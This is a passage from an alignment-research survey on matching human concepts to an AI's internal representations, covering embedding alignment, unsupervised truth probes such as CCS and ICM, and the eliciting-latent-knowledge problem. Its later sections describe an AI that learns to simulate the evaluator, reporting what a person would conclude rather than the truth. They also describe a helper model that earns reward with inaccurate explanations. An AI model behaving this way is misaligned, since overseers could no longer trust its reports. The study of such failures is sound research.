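Several of the obstacles are specific to languages or to old methods. The units inside an AI have no case endings, although one human concept may still correspond to several units. A single direction that dominates all the others is easy to detect and remove without labels. A model trained on trillions of words won't be as short of data as Quechua, except for concepts that rarely appear in its training data.

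The shortage could also occur on the human side of the match. Word vectors are easy to get, but they reflect how people write about things. If the distances have to come from people's own judgements, 10,000 concepts would require judging about 50 million pairs.

The failures between different texts and different algorithms are more likely to carry over to matching a person with a machine. The two learn from different experience and in different ways, and we can't retrain the person with the machine's algorithm to make their structures comparable. English vectors failed to match other English vectors even when the two sets differed much less than a person and a machine do. Newer search methods may do better, as they did for Japanese, but Iterative Dimension Reduction has been shown to work only on vectors from the same algorithm.

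Missing counterparts could well be a bigger problem between human and AI concepts than between languages. People wrote all the texts in these experiments, and people everywhere have similar bodies and senses. A model trained on human writing picks up many of our categories, so its concepts may be no harder to match than those of another language. But a system trained on readings from a chemical plant could have categories that no language has.

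The most useful result for anyone attempting such a match is probably that the programs needed so few anchors. Identical spellings won't be available as anchors, since they exist only because languages borrow from each other. But researchers can show a language model the word "diamond" and record which units respond, and they can show a robot a diamond. If a hundred or so anchors like these worked as well as a similar number did for Japanese, relations could help find the counterparts of many other concepts.

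Some of the anchors are worth holding back as a test. With 20,000 candidates for each concept, a failed match would almost certainly get all 20 held-back pairs wrong, so even five correct answers would show that the search had found real structure. The match for diamond could still be wrong, since the Japanese match passes such a test easily even though half of its words have the wrong translation.

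## Text encoders, images and captions: matching neural networks without pairs

Since 2025, researchers have tried matching without a dictionary on neural networks that represent whole sentences, photographs and brain scans. These networks are closer to a modern AI than word vectors are, but they are harder to match in one respect, because two networks may have processed entirely different texts or pictures. The program therefore can't just pair items from two lists, as it can with two languages, whose limited vocabularies mostly overlap.

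### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reason to expect such matching to work. It proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they have different training objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are like two shadows of one scene, and a model that learns enough from either kind of data should end up representing the scene. The paper also argues that few ways of representing the world suit many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find one of them.

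They tested this on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision model and of its caption in a language model, then counted how many items appeared in both sets. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those from the vision models. They accept that convergence may have limits, because different senses capture different information. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

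Their test relied on knowing which caption belonged to which picture. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim that a program can learn to translate between two networks' vectors without any matched pairs. This claim, which they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is stronger but also narrower, because it covers only networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text.

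### Translating between text encoders

A text encoder turns a passage into a single vector. Suppose a thief steals a database of these vectors but has neither the passages nor the encoder that produced them. Jha and colleagues' program, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of an encoder the thief has, and existing tools can then recover some of what the passages said.

The program sends both encoders' vectors through a shared network into a common space and out again. As in Conneau's method for word vectors, it is trained to fool discriminators. Training also penalizes changes to a vector after it goes to the common space and back, or to the other encoder's space and back, and changes to the similarities between texts after translation.

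Jha and colleagues gave vec2vec a million passages from each encoder, with no passage in both sets. They then translated vectors for new passages and looked for the right match among 8,192 candidates. The right match ranked first between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the encoders. Six of the 20 translations were between encoders based on the same network, BERT, which in effect acted as a hidden anchor: their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. But vec2vec averaged 95% on the other 14, where the untranslated vectors almost never matched.

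Jha and colleagues also tried several standard matching programs on those 14, including Gromov–Wasserstein. They made the task easier by giving these programs the same 8,192 passages from both encoders, yet the programs found almost none of the correct pairs. Since vec2vec could translate between the same encoders, the two spaces must share a lot of structure, which the other programs probably failed to find.

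The translations were less reliable on text unlike the search queries and Wikipedia passages the program had learned from. For one pair of encoders, accuracy was 84% on text similar to those sources but only 1% on hospital records. The right record still ranked about 1,400th out of 8,192 on average, compared with about 4,096th by chance. Hospital records probably resemble each other closely, so a small error in translation can put many wrong records ahead of the right one.

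Training vec2vec is also slow and unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) introduces a simpler method that takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar reasoned that two large samples of text should cover the same themes even if they have no sentence in common. His program therefore groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters, matches the two sets of cluster centres by comparing the similarities within each set, and uses the matched centres as reference points for matching the other vectors.

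With 60,000 sentences in total, the method ranked the right sentence first 96% to 100% of the time. One pair of encoders often gave poorer results until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30, but even the failed runs got about 90% right. The method assumes that both sets of sentences come from the same kind of source, since otherwise the themes might not correspond.

### Photographs and captions

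*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, October 2026) extended this approach to images and text. Its program, GeoWarP, receives one set of vectors from a vision model and another from a language model, with no information about which caption goes with which photograph.

It first takes 10,000 photographs and 10,000 captions at random and groups each set into 30 clusters. These might correspond to themes such as food, trains or baseball, but the program has no names for them. It then matches the photograph clusters to the caption clusters. If K is the table of similarities between the centres of the photograph clusters, and L is the same table for the captions, both adjusted to have an average of zero in every row and column, it looks for the order of the caption clusters that maximises

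CKA(K, L) = Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all i and j. CKA stands for centred kernel alignment, and it is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Reordering the clusters leaves the denominator unchanged, so this is the same problem as minimising the squared differences between two tables, with similarities in place of distances.

The program repeats the clustering and matching 30 times with new samples, because any single match may be poor. It scores each photograph x against each caption y by averaging (x · a)(y · b) over all matched pairs of centres a and b. Suppose there are only two themes, food and trains, and a photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to the food centre and 0.1 to the train centre. A caption with similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 scores (0.56 + 0.02)/2 = 0.29, while one with 0.1 and 0.9 scores (0.08 + 0.09)/2 = 0.085. The first caption is the better candidate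 because, like the photograph, it is close to the food centre.

Using these scores, GeoWarP pairs photographs with captions one to one and finds the best rotation for those pairs by Procrustes analysis. It then refines the rotation over 100 rounds. In each round it draws new samples, rotates the photographs' vectors, finds the one-to-one pairing that best matches them to nearby captions, and recomputes the rotation.

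Schnaus and colleagues scored the result by the share of candidates that rank above the true match. A perfect method scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. They tested 21 combinations of vision and language models on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs.

| Method | Known pairs used in training | Average share ranked above the true match | Equivalent among 5,000 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
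| Guessing | none | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| mini-vec2vec | none | 0.223 | 1,115 |
| GeoWarP | none | 0.154 | 770 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.0006 | 3 |

CLIP is a model that learned images and text together from captioned pictures. The original vec2vec was generally close to guessing on this task.

GeoWarP's result is far worse than CLIP's but good enough for some rough classification. Schnaus and colleagues used the rotation to map photographs from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes such as dogs and ships, into the language model's space, then chose the class with the nearest description. The choice was right 47.4% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance, and one pair of models reached 79.6%. On two harder sets with 100 classes each, the right class was among the top five only 30.1% and 26.5% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

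The program doesn't depend on the captions describing the same photographs. When the captions came from a different collection, the average share ranked above the true match rose only to 0.236. But people had written the captions in both collections to describe pictures, and Schnaus and colleagues point out that much of the text on the web describes nothing visible.

The same program matched text encoders to each other with an error of 0.0000, so the poorer results for photographs probably come mostly from real differences between the two spaces. The search may still cause some of the errors, because a few known pairs help a lot. GeoWarP can use such pairs both to match clusters and to compute the rotation. For one combination of models, GeoWarP with 20 pairs equaled or beat five of seven earlier methods with 1,000. Those earlier methods needed at least 100 pairs to equal GeoWarP with none.

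Schnaus and colleagues also used the match to generate images from captions. With no pairs, the images usually showed the right sort of object and scene but often had the wrong details. Providing up to 100 pairs improved the details.

Anyone using the method without pairs also needs to know whether to trust the result. Across seven scientific fields, CKA explained 69% of the variation in how well GeoWarP performed. But measuring CKA between two models requires knowing which items correspond, and Schnaus and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably predict success from unpaired data.

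### Matching one brain to another

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) applied Dar's method to brain scans of eight people, who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each. For each person, the researchers trained an encoder to give similar vectors to repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then looked for rotations that would map one person's vectors onto another's, using no photographs that both people had seen.

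To test the rotations, they used 515 photographs that all eight had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method ranked the other person's response to the same photograph first 78% of the time, where chance is 0.2%. Combining the rotations into a single space for all eight people raised this to 82%. Rotations fitted on known pairs reached 88%, so fitting without pairs lowered accuracy surprisingly little.

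The researchers chose between runs without looking at the answers. They computed ten candidate rotations for each pair of people and kept the most consistent set, so that going from Ann to Bob to Carol gave nearly the same result as going from Ann to Carol directly. This can expose random errors but can miss symmetrical ones, because every such route would still agree if half the group were matched to the other half in mirror image.

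All eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which probably helped them match. The English word vectors that failed to match each other came from different algorithms. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the encoder's contribution from the brain's.

They also compared the brain vectors with those of artificial networks, this time using known pairs. The best rotation from a vision model's vectors to a person's brain vectors ranked the right photograph first 29% of the time. The best linear map, which could also stretch the space, reached 51%. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to matching a person with a machine. Even with thousands of known pairs, its accuracy was well below the 82% reached between people without any.

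### Rotating one cloud of points onto another

*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that aligns two sets of vectors without using clusters. The method places both sets on a sphere and rotates one until its dense regions lie over those of the other. It searches for the rotation that maximises the average of exp(−θᵢⱼ²/2σ²) over all i and j, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between rotated point i and point j of the other set, and σ sets how close two points must be to count as overlapping.

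The researchers trained pairs of identical networks to classify images, then used the rotation to join the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. Without anchors, the joined networks classified 96.55% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 96.79% when they fitted the rotation on 1,024 known pairs. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 72.80% and 73.48%, and on a set with 100 classes, 31.20% and 34.51%.

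These results are slightly less impressive than they look. The joined network only has to name the right class, so it could succeed without matching individual images correctly. The program also needed 50 random starts, although the highest-scoring starts tended to give good matches. It often still needed anchors for more complicated spaces, such as those of CLIP or word vectors. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that success depends on "how little symmetry is present", which agrees with the theorem that the correct match is unique only if the data have no symmetry.

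### How much the models really agree

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures of similarity, including CKA, make large networks look more alike than they are. If two networks give each item 4,096 numbers and we compare them on 1,024 items, CKA will be about 0.8 even if all the numbers are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, which raises the highest score by chance alone.

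Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, recording how high the scores went by chance, and counting only the excess. This lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The overlap between neighbourhoods still rose with ability (correlation about 0.85), but the distances within those neighbourhoods didn't agree. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on how far apart they are. This is discouraging for any method that compares tables of distances.

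Even the agreement about neighbours may be only rough. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test with far more items. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures and captions, but only 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. A larger collection makes the test harder, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because two language models or two vision models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

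They explain the drop with photographs of cars. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, it may reasonably be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed about the same at every size. Ten items out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they think Gröger's neighbourhoods were too large to show agreement about details.

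Short captions leave out a lot, which could explain some of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues therefore had a language model write captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They conclude that vision and language models both represent fine detail but arrange it differently. Their correlations between the models' tables of distances fit this conclusion less well. Across all the images, the correlation between a vision model and a language model reached only 51–58% of the level between two vision models, but within a single class of object it reached 77–85%, so the models do seem to share some of the detail.

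Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that separately trained vision and language models can agree as closely as models trained to match images with text, but much less closely than two vision models or two language models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the trend towards agreement in larger models weakens as the test for matching distances gets stricter. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the original hypothesis predicts complete agreement, but the evidence for it is overlapping neighbourhoods, a much weaker condition.

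Larger language models may not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with vision models levelled off among recent language models, at least when they ranked the language models by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The training method may matter more than size. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters that agreed with vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. They think predicting the next word is an inefficient way to reach such agreement.

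### The right region and the right item

These experiments suggest that when two models learn from different kinds of data, matching by relations alone usually finds the right region but often not the right item. The right region is enough for many purposes, such as searching a photograph collection for "food", where it doesn't matter if the program confuses soup with stew. It isn't enough for a goal, which has to refer to one particular thing.

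Diamond could easily cause the same problem as the cars. A vision model may place a cut diamond next to cubic zirconia because they look alike, while a language model places diamond next to rubies and engagement rings because people write about them together. A rough match would correctly pair the two models' groups of gemstones, but might pair the language model's diamond with the vision model's cubic zirconia.

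If GeoWarP's average error applied to 65,000 unlabelled units, about 10,000 of them would rank above the right one. Even with CLIP's error, about 39 would. Captions are a harsh test, because "a man riding a wave" describes many photographs equally well, and a concept such as diamond may be more distinctive. But both errors are still much too large to identify the concept a goal refers to.

A match fitted with anchors can extend to words outside the anchor set. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) matched individual words instead of captions. For each word, they found the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation from a language model trained only on text to a model that answers questions about pictures, using 1,446 known words that did not include "elephant" or "dog". When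 they rotated the difference between the directions for those two words into the second model and added it to a photograph of a dog, the model answered that it saw an elephant.

This is strong evidence that the two models have counterparts for ordinary concepts. A similar rotation worked with image classifiers never trained on text, so the match doesn't depend on training a model on images and words together. But an elephant is very different from a dog, so the experiment would be closer to our problem if it replaced a diamond with cubic zirconia and tested which one the model identified.

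### Records of one human world

All the vision and language models in these experiments learned from records that people made. People decide what to photograph and what to write about, and they tend to choose the same things. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect agreement about broad categories anyway, because data from the internet overlap. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that the models share structure but argue that it may reflect human bodies, cultures and surroundings instead of reality itself. If so, a model that learned from very different data might not share it.

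Balestriero and LeCun make a similar assumption in their theory of when such convergence must happen. They prove that the representations in image and text models will match up to a rotation if both kinds of data show the same world, and if the examples that training treats as alike correspond to the same states of that world. Photographs and captions only partly meet this condition. Two captions may be treated as alike because they mention the same make of car, while two photographs are treated as alike because they were taken from the same angle.

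Matching can also work on data that aren't about human interests. Schnaus and colleagues matched two kinds of measurement on blood cells, one showing which genes were active and the other which stretches of DNA were open. On average, 8.9% of cells ranked above the true match, a better result than for photographs and captions. People didn't choose how those cells vary, but both instruments measured the same kinds of cell. So an AI that learned about diamond from laboratory instruments might still have a concept that matches a chemist's, provided the human side of the match included chemists' measurements as well as what people write about jewellery.

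## Truth inside a language model: searching by logical consistency alone

### A model fluent in English and Klingon

In 2020, Paul Christiano described a translation problem in which the right answer may well exist but nobody can check it. We have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no translations and nobody who speaks both. We train a language model on both until it writes fluently in each. It has probably learned enough to explain a Klingon sentence in English, even when a word has no translation and the model has to describe a small animal a bit like a frog. But it isn't clear how to train it to give such explanations, because nobody can tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds right.

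Programs that match word vectors can sometimes build a dictionary without any examples. Christiano thought such methods were impressive but too specific to translation, and he wanted a model that could also explain what it was unsure of. He considered the usual ways of training a model with human judgements, and each has a problem. A person who can't read Klingon can't rate two explanations of a Klingon sentence. We could have two models debate whether *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success", but the evidence is spread thinly over many phrases, and the models would have to agree on what the other words in those phrases mean. We could also ask the model to complete a sentence beginning "The researchers analysed this phrase and concluded that it means". At best, the completion would predict what human researchers would conclude, which might be wrong.

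Christiano himself suggested training a helper model to explain Klingon phrases to a person, and rewarding it when the person then predicts the next Klingon word correctly. One reader pointed out that the helper could earn this reward without explaining the text accurately. If the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper can say that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, regardless of its actual subject, and the person will still predict the right word. Ruling out such helpers would require a good prior judgement of which explanations are likely, and Christiano called the idea a vague hope.

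### Searching for truth with pairs of answers

Truth looks easier to find than the meaning of *qapla*, because we already know some of its relations. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used these two constraints to search for truth inside language models without labelled examples. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), is probably the closest anyone has come to locating a single concept in a language model by its relations.

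The program takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" (call this text x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻). The language model turns each text into a vector φ(x). CCS then looks for a direction θ and an offset b, which together make up a *probe*:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so we can read p(x) as the probability that the text is true. The search minimises the average over all questions of

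[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 1 and 0 give zero.

A direction that tracks only whether the text ends in "Yes" fits these conditions perfectly but has nothing to do with truth. Before searching, Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average "Yes" vector from the vector of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" vector from that of each "No" text.

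They tested CCS on ten sets of questions, including whether a film review was positive and which of two endings suited a story. These are the average accuracies for five language models of the time:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Direction of greatest variation | 70.1% |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% |

CCS also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before the question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Only one model clearly did worse with these answers added. Its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked it directly, but rose slightly with CCS, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They had hoped to show that the model could repeat falsehoods while still representing the truth. But putting correct answers before the question had much the same effect, so the strangeness of the text may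 have caused the drop.

In 2022 these were encouraging results for a method that used no labels. But the method in the third row of the table scored only about one point lower than CCS, even though it doesn't use logic to choose a direction. It takes the difference between the two vectors for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most.

### True and false can change places

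Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. If the "yes" and "no" answers to a question had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they now have 0.1 and 0.9. The preferred answer changes from yes to no, but the loss stays the same. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't determine which group is the true one. The mirror image of the corridor is a similar symmetry. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the correct answers and reported the better one, so their evaluation used one bit of outside information to choose the true group.

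They also suggested a way to identify the false group without it. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so the group that contains the "and" statement is the false one.

We can use sentences containing "and" to tell true from false only if we know which word means "and". "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. If we swap true and false throughout, it becomes false only when both parts are false, which is how "or" behaves. The swap also turns "or" into "and" and leaves negation unchanged, so logical consistency alone can't show which labeling is right. In English, we can tell because we already know what "and" means. For a language we didn't understand, we would need other evidence, perhaps that its speakers assert more truths than falsehoods,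 if they do.

### Any answers can be consistent

A single swap would be easy to fix, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the ambiguity is far larger. Suppose an arbitrary rule assigns yes or no to each question, such as yes whenever the question has an even number of letters. If p(x⁺) is 1 and p(x⁻) is 0 when the assigned answer is yes, and the reverse when it is no, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. With 600 questions, 2⁶⁰⁰ sets of answers achieve zero loss.

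Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Starting from any probe, we can reverse the answers to whichever questions we like without changing the loss. (This needs a small correction, which Farquhar and colleagues make, because the original loss slightly favours low probabilities.)

The freedom comes from how few relations the method uses. It relates each statement only to its own negation, so the structure consists of separate pairs, and each pair can be flipped independently. The only constraint across questions is that one direction has to work for all of them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their theorems don't guarantee such a direction for every silly rule, but with few questions there usually is one. The vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, have 4,096 coordinates, and 600 questions give only 1,200 vectors. If those vectors are close to linearly independent, some direction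 fits almost any set of answers, just as an unrestricted linear map can fit concepts in the wrong order. Many more questions would rule out most silly rules, but not those that correspond to something the model represents.

Kaarel Hänni treats CCS as one case of a general programme of writing down the relations that a concept satisfies and then searching a model for features that satisfy them. He compares this to forming a Ramsey sentence, but with the candidates limited to features the model has learned. This useful restriction plays much the same role as naturalness did for Lewis. The search could also use more logical constraints, such as every rule of inference, and Hänni counts labelled examples as further constraints of the same kind.

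He also considers searching for what a model prefers, which is closer to the problem of goals. Rational preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, so we could look for a feature that obeys them. But a ranking of gambles by the expected value of any quantity also obeys them, so a search for how much an AI values diamond could return how much clay it expects.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which of the many consistent features the search finds in practice. They added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts containing film reviews. With the language model Chinchilla, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the level of guessing. The methods that look for the greatest variation or for clusters had sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results depended on its random start, but in many runs it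 identified the added word every time.

Nobody would collect data like that by accident, so the next experiment added a character's opinion instead. The prompt said that Alice was an expert on reviews and that everyone copied her answers, and it gave her verdict, chosen at random, after each review. CCS and the other unsupervised methods mostly found Alice's verdict rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the text matches the earlier one, rather than represent her opinion as such.

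In a third experiment, the prompt contained examples in which Alice classified texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. It did not include her verdict on the new text to be classified. For new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, though they did well on other topics. The other methods mostly stayed accurate.

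A researcher who knows about a distractor can remove it, as Burns and colleagues did with the final "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a similar method for unknown distractors, which groups the vectors into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. But once the most prominent feature is removed, the next most prominent one may also be something other than truth.

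Distractors like Alice are likely to be the hardest to remove. A model that predicts human writing does better if it keeps track of what different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns argued that there would be only a few such features, so we could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model. I expect stricter logical tests to remove some of these, because most people contradict themselves somewhere.

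 A careful person with one false premise would still pass them.

### Labels that predict each other

A later method relates different questions to one another, which CCS doesn't do. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the rest. They call the method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). If yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, the score of a set of labels is

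α · Σ over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

Here P is the probability that the language model gives to the label after reading the other examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts of the score. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same sum, both labelled true. The search starts from about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

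| Task | Trained on given labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The results were so close to those from training on real labels that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They reran the method on a copy of the data without the labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

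The true–false swap doesn't seem to be a problem for ICM. On the test of common misconceptions, starting with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, probably because the prompts use the words "True" and "False", which the model has seen people use correctly many times. If the labels were "Banana" and "Shed", the reversed labels would probably be just as easy to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly describes methods of this kind as semi-supervised overall, because the search for coherence uses no labels but relies on what the model learned beforehand. ICM's success is therefore good evidence that models contain concepts like ours, but weaker evidence that relations alone can find them.

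### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected to be impossible. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model could have detected the word "sun", but nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered, and other ideas of a good poem were more *salient* (more prominent in how the model represents poems).

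Someone who wants diamond without any carbon-13 is in much the same position as the lover of sun poems. The model may represent both the chemist's concept of diamond and the jeweller's. Each may be perfectly coherent, so checking for coherence can't determine which one the person means.

Naming the concept in the prompt doesn't reliably solve this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) labelled political statements separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. They tested CCS, several other methods and a relative of ICM that needs less compute. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods' answers matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. In another test, they presented two solutions to a maths problem and added a character who agreed with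 one of them at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points, whereas changing the tense of a solution made little difference.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on a mix of maths solutions and political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but all the methods were about as confident about both. This is a failure of existence, because the methods treated the opinions as if they had truth values. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed, since people would most want these methods where they have no known correct answers to check against.

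### Truth directions in newer work

Other researchers start from labelled statements and ask whether a single direction for truth exists. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 4, the probes classified new sentences of this kind almost perfectly. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly every sentence containing "not". Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well.

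The early probes had apparently found something like "the city and the country go together", which matches truth unless the statement contains "not". Directions for arithmetic emerged only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts worked less well on statements that took several steps to check. Telling the model to judge correctness also changed the directions. A model may have several partial counterparts of truth instead of one.

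*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published results for truth probes with the accuracy a program could achieve from the wording alone. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations classified negated statements about Spanish translations with 96% accuracy in one model and 99% in a larger one, where wording alone gave 50%. However, probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored only 7% and 55% on statements that one number is smaller. Reversing every answer from the smaller model's probe would have given 93%, so it had probably learned whether the first number was larger.

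Burns and colleagues wanted to recover knowledge that a model has but doesn't express, but there may be less of it than they hoped. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses a direction computed from fifty labelled examples and concludes that the answer is mostly no.

### Reporting the facts or predicting the human answer

Fifty labels are easy to collect, and they might be enough to identify which concept we mean. Suppose the concept is one of 65,000 candidates in a model. If each yes-or-no label ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 16 labels would be enough.

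This works only if the candidates disagree about questions that we can answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report on latent knowledge describes two candidates that give the same answers to those questions. A *direct translator* answers according to what the AI's own model represents, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. A *human simulator* answers as a person would from the available evidence, such as the picture from the vault's camera. We would also get this second kind of answer by asking the Klingon model what researchers concluded.

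The two give the same answer whenever the AI and the person are both right. When only the person is wrong, the label matches the simulator's answer, as when the labeller mistook cubic zirconia for diamond. Better labels, such as those from an expert who tests the stone, would exclude a simulator of the untrained person but would still fit a simulator of the expert.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this in two theorems. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs as well as possible in training simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest AI or a simulator. The paper's example is an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if an engineer labels every training example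 correctly, the AI may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code is correct, and these differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorems assume that the person and the AI describe the world with the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The difficulty therefore remains even when every human concept has a counterpart. But the second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies to training that favours none of the AIs that do equally well on the training examples, and real training does favour some. It may favour simple solutions, for example. The direct translator could be the simpler one, or the more complicated one if the AI's model of the vault is very unlike ours while its model of people is good. Labels alone don't determine which is simpler, so the argument from a finite set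 of answers fails unless we know something about how the AI generalises.

Varying the evaluator is one way to influence this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of different quality, gives it information about the quality of the current evaluator, and then asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal one. The model can then extrapolate from a trend instead of copying a single standard, although it still has to extrapolate correctly.

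Another idea is to start with a few labels and use them to produce more. Suppose a procedure could take any set of correctly labelled cases and produce a reporter that never gives a false yes and settles at least one new case. We could add the new answers to the set and repeat. For this to work, the reporters must almost never give a false yes. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing an error, a hundred rounds would all succeed only about 37% of the time. The new cases might also be trivial, such as logical consequences of the old ones, and the process could stop long before it reached a question that people find hard.

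It should stop somewhere, because some extensions depend on what we care about. Suppose a surgical robot could rebuild a sick dog as its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would all work, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. We can't work out from labels for ordinary dogs whether to call this one healthy. A diamond rebuilt in the same way would still be the diamond in the vault, and most owners wouldn't mind.

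## Features from sparse autoencoders: whether there are fixed units to match

Sixteen labels can identify one candidate among 65,000 only if the 65,000 include the right one. Colour experiments start from a list that the experimenter chose, and translation programs start from the words of a language. A language model has only vectors, so researchers first have to divide its activity into units that could each stand for a concept. They often use a sparse autoencoder, which can produce quite different lists of units from the same model.

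### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector x. A sparse autoencoder turns x into a longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

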